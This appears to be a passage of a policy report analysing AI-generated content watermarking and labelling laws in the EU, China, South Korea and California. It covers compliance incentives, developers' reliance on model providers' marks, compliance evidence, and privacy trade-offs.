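The Parliament and Council attributed the longer delays to late technical standards and to national authorities that didn't yet exist. That explanation is reasonable, since a company can't easily build a system to an unfinished standard. But the delay may last longer than the table shows, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. Until then, the vendor can keep selling new copies of it.

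A vendor could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without the required logs. Software rarely stays the same for long, so many vendors will lose this exemption when they update their products, but those that launch early and change little will benefit. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

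### The code of practice

The Act lets providers choose how to mark content. A single technique is enough if it is effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems, as far as this is technically feasible. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a stricter voluntary code in June. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) compares the two and lists both signed metadata and an invisible watermark as mandatory under the code.

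A third, optional technique is to keep a database of fingerprints or logs of a company's output and compare suspicious content with it. IPTC describes this option and points out that, although the code doesn't name C2PA, no other technology meets the code's metadata requirements. Companies that sign the code must also provide a detection tool, normally for free, according to the law firm PLMJ.

CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about half of the signatories were small or recently founded companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the part for providers. Google announced its decision to sign in Massin (2026), *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, nine days before the duty began.

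Signing the code makes it simpler to deal with regulators. The Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the code, while companies that don't sign have to explain their own methods and can expect more requests for information. Regulators may also reduce a fine for a company that followed the code.

That is a real advantage, but it does not guarantee protection. The Parliament and Council say such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. Their amendments also removed the Commission's power to adopt common marking rules through an implementing act, a kind of binding secondary law. If large companies left the code, the Commission would find it harder to make the code's details compulsory, though Article 50 itself would still apply.

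### China, South Korea and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. If a service makes content that could mislead the public, it must add a visible or audible label by default. It must also add metadata to the file, including the provider's name or code and a number for the content.

Article 9 of the measures lets a user ask for a copy without the visible label, though the hidden label remains in the file. The provider may agree after making clear in the user agreement that the user is responsible for labelling the content. It must then keep records, including who received the copy, for at least six months.

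ChatGPT does roughly the opposite with images, adding a visible mark only when users ask for one. The Chinese default is better for viewers because someone who plans to deceive them has to request an unmarked copy, which leaves a record. A film-maker can still get an unmarked image. But the records could also help the authorities identify a satirist, and a dishonest user can crop out the label without making a request.

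China also requires social media companies to check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find it. If the label is missing but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform finds other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. This catches some files that have lost their metadata, though a mistaken label could cast doubt on a genuine photograph.

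South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users about it in advance and to mark the output. For most content, the implementing decree allows a machine-readable mark if the company also informs the user at least once. Realistic fakes need a notice or label that people can clearly recognise. The duties apply to companies that provide AI products or services, not to people who only use them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

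California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their developers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The Act doesn't cover text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million.

AB 853, a 2025 amendment, delayed the start of these duties from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added new ones. From 2027, large online platforms must check the content they distribute for standard provenance data and let users inspect that data. They also may not knowingly remove it, where technically feasible. Websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the required marks. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option to mark genuine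 recordings.

| | Visible mark | Machine-readable mark | Duty on platforms to show marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required when professionals publish deepfakes | Required | None |
| China | On by default, and users can request a copy without it | Required | Check uploads and label them |
| South Korea | Clear notice or label required for realistic fakes | One permitted method for other content | None in the AI Basic Act |
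| California | Optional for the user | Required, but not for text | Required from 2027 |

### How a duty changes a product

A feature's usage rate matters much less when the law requires the feature. Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion would save €1 million a year by dropping its invisible watermark. Under the EU's rules, its maximum fine is €300 million. If dropping the watermark carried a 5% chance each year of a €30 million fine, the expected cost would be €1.5 million a year. That is more than the company would save, so it would keep the watermark even if hardly anyone used the detector.

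For a start-up with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum fine is €60,000, and the same calculation gives an expected cost of only €300. Such a small company could therefore ignore the rule at little financial risk, unless a regulator could order its product off the market or a large customer asked for proof of compliance. The lower limit protects small companies from ruin but deters them much less.

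Which safeguards companies keep depends on exactly what the law requires. The EU requires providers to add only machine-readable marks, so Google could make Gemini's visible logo optional there and leave the labelling of deepfakes to the people who publish them. OpenAI's decision to watermark text automatically in the EU but not in California is also consistent with the difference between their laws.

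A company can't meet the EU's rules by moving a required label out of sight. The Commission lists information hidden under layers of menus as an example of failing to inform people clearly. Meta's platforms put the label for AI-edited posts in a menu, so an advertiser who published an edited deepfake and relied on that label alone would probably break the rules. Meta wouldn't necessarily be at fault, because a platform that only distributes other people's content isn't a deployer.

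The July amendments also made one kind of filter nearly compulsory. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The Parliament and Council explain that the ban also covers general systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably produce such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A provider can let its customers decide whether to use other content filters, but leaving this one off would be a large risk.

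### Developers who depend on someone else's mark

Many companies build products on models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Conventus Law, such a company can count as the provider under Article 50, which makes it responsible for marking and detection. The Commission lets the company rely on the model developer's mark but still expects it to show that it complies.

This is why developers were asking Google in 2026 whether text from the Gemini API was watermarked. The first question in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* came from a developer who runs a small game in the EU and needed a statement to cite in a compliance file. The developer had found no answer in Google's documentation or in a live response from the API.

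After someone replying for Google confirmed the watermark, developers asked when it had started, which models it covered and how to detect it. A later reply referred them to Google's transparency documents and said that forum posts were not legal advice. It also confirmed that no public tool could check text from the API for the watermark. A detection service for text was in development but had no release date.

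Google's watermark might therefore satisfy half of these developers' duty but leave them unable to satisfy the other half, because Google holds the key and they can't build a detector without it. The Commission allows an exception for content that a player sees once and nobody stores, if marking isn't technically feasible and players know AI is involved. The game's developer might qualify, but it would be hard to argue that marking isn't feasible if Google already marks the text.

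Another developer in the thread provides a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain. Its messages stay on the customer's phone, so the exception wouldn't help. The watermark probably wouldn't do much either. Uuk, summarising a Euractiv report, says watermarking can harm the quality of text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and a reply about a table for four is much shorter. The separate duty to tell customers they are talking to an AI system protects them better, because they see the notice before they rely on the answer.

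Google is better placed than these developers to solve the problem, since one detector could serve all of them. According to Conventus Law, the second draft of the EU's code required model companies that signed it to build the mark into their models, while the EU's draft guidelines only recommended this. A model company with no firm duty to help the developers who build on its models has limited reason to hurry, though customers who need proof could move to a rival that provides it.

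### How many companies comply?

The best baseline predates the EU's duties. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators. They judged that 19 (38%) had adequate watermarking and four (8%) had adequate deepfake labels.

Nobody had to comply in March 2025, so these figures don't measure lawbreaking. The second figure also needs careful interpretation because the duty to label a deepfake falls on the professional who publishes it, who may not be the generator's developer. The researchers divided the market into four situations partly because the duties differ between them. Still, the survey shows that voluntary marking left most of these generators without an adequate watermark, even though the Act had been in force for months and every provider could anticipate the deadline.

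Repeating the survey on the same generators in 2027 would be the clearest test of the law's effect. The evidence gathered since the survey measures other things. Indicator looked for companies' detectors in August 2026, when the marking duty had just begun for new systems and older ones still had a grace period. It had earlier tested whether social media platforms displayed marks, which the AI Act doesn't require them to do.

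The number of signatories is even weaker evidence. Companies that sign the code promise to mark their output, but Indicator's tests found wide gaps between what platforms had promised earlier and what they did. Companies that already have a good watermark are also more likely to sign, so a high compliance rate among signatories would be little evidence that other companies comply.

Regulators have had almost no time to enforce these laws. The EU's grace period for older generators ended on 2 December 2026, and South Korea is not issuing fines during its law's first year, which runs into 2027. So far, companies have mostly been responding to the threat of a penalty. That threat evidently helped turn OpenAI's finished text watermark project into a product, but it will weaken if regulators never act on it.

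### Marks that nobody reads

Critics argue that a provider can comply with Article 50 without informing anyone. Ball (2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* and gives the example of a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. IP STARS raises a similar objection and asks how often readers check content with a detection tool.

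The wording of the guidelines supports them. The Act requires that people receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For hidden marks, the Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone who wants to check the content opens the detector. People who suspect nothing, and are therefore easiest to fool, never open it and so never receive the information.

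Platforms could inform such people by labelling posts that carry hidden marks, but the Commission only encourages them to preserve and show the marks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks, but it lists prominent markings on deceptive content only as one possible measure. Platforms may also have a commercial reason to hesitate. Uuk summarises a POLITICO article in which Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement falls significantly once people know that AI made something.

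This objection is a sound criticism of how the EU divides duties, but it isn't a good reason to abolish the marks. China's measures and California's 2027 rules address it more directly by requiring platforms to look for marks and show what they find. Platforms can only do that if files contain marks, so the EU's rule provides a necessary part but leaves checking for marks and showing the results to companies that may not want to do it.

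### Cost, privacy and outdated techniques

A small developer's cost depends mostly on where its model comes from. If it buys text from a company with a working watermark and a public detector, it has to do little except document them. If it runs an open model, it may have to add both itself, because the Act's transparency duties also apply to open-source systems. The Commission lets providers take cost into account, but it treats technical feasibility as an objective question, independent of a company's resources.

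It exempts some technical documents that stay inside a company, and accepts simpler metadata for closed products such as a car's navigation system. These exceptions are sensible because the output is unlikely to deceive the public. A shared detector would help small companies more than further exemptions, since a small company's exempt image generator could produce convincing fakes as easily as a large company's.

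Some kinds of mark pose a greater privacy risk than others. Anthropic's text watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, but metadata can include names, times and account numbers. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) objected that the second draft of the code mentioned privacy for watermarks and fingerprinting but not for signed metadata, the most widely applicable method. A journalist who edits a video with an AI tool could be in danger if the file revealed who had worked on it.

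The Commission later wrote in its guidelines that marks should show how content was made, not who made it, and that companies should delete any personal data once a check is finished. This largely resolves the objection for marks, if companies follow the guidelines. China's records of people who request unlabelled content are harder to reconcile with this principle, because they are meant to connect content with a person.

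The logs that the AI Act requires carry a similar risk. A thief could steal records of job applications or face searches, which contain sensitive information about people who may never have agreed to be recorded. The Act makes the six-month minimum subject to data protection law, which limits unnecessary collection. But someone who suspects discrimination needs those records, and could find after seven months that the employer has deleted them. A company can reduce both problems by restricting access to the logs and keeping the relevant entries longer if someone complains.

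A rule can also commit companies to a technique that doesn't work well. For example, OpenAI's text watermark is easy to remove by editing, but the EU's deadline gave the company a strong reason to release it. Once hundreds of companies have paid for such a system, they may resist replacing it.

The EU has taken some precautions against this. The Commission expects providers to update their marks as technology improves, and it lets companies rely on their own detectors only until common standards exist. The code is more specific than the Act, but it is voluntary, so the Commission can revise it without changing the law. The greater risk is probably in metadata, where only C2PA meets the code's requirements in practice. A common format helps platforms read each other's files, but a company with a better format would have to persuade every platform to support it.
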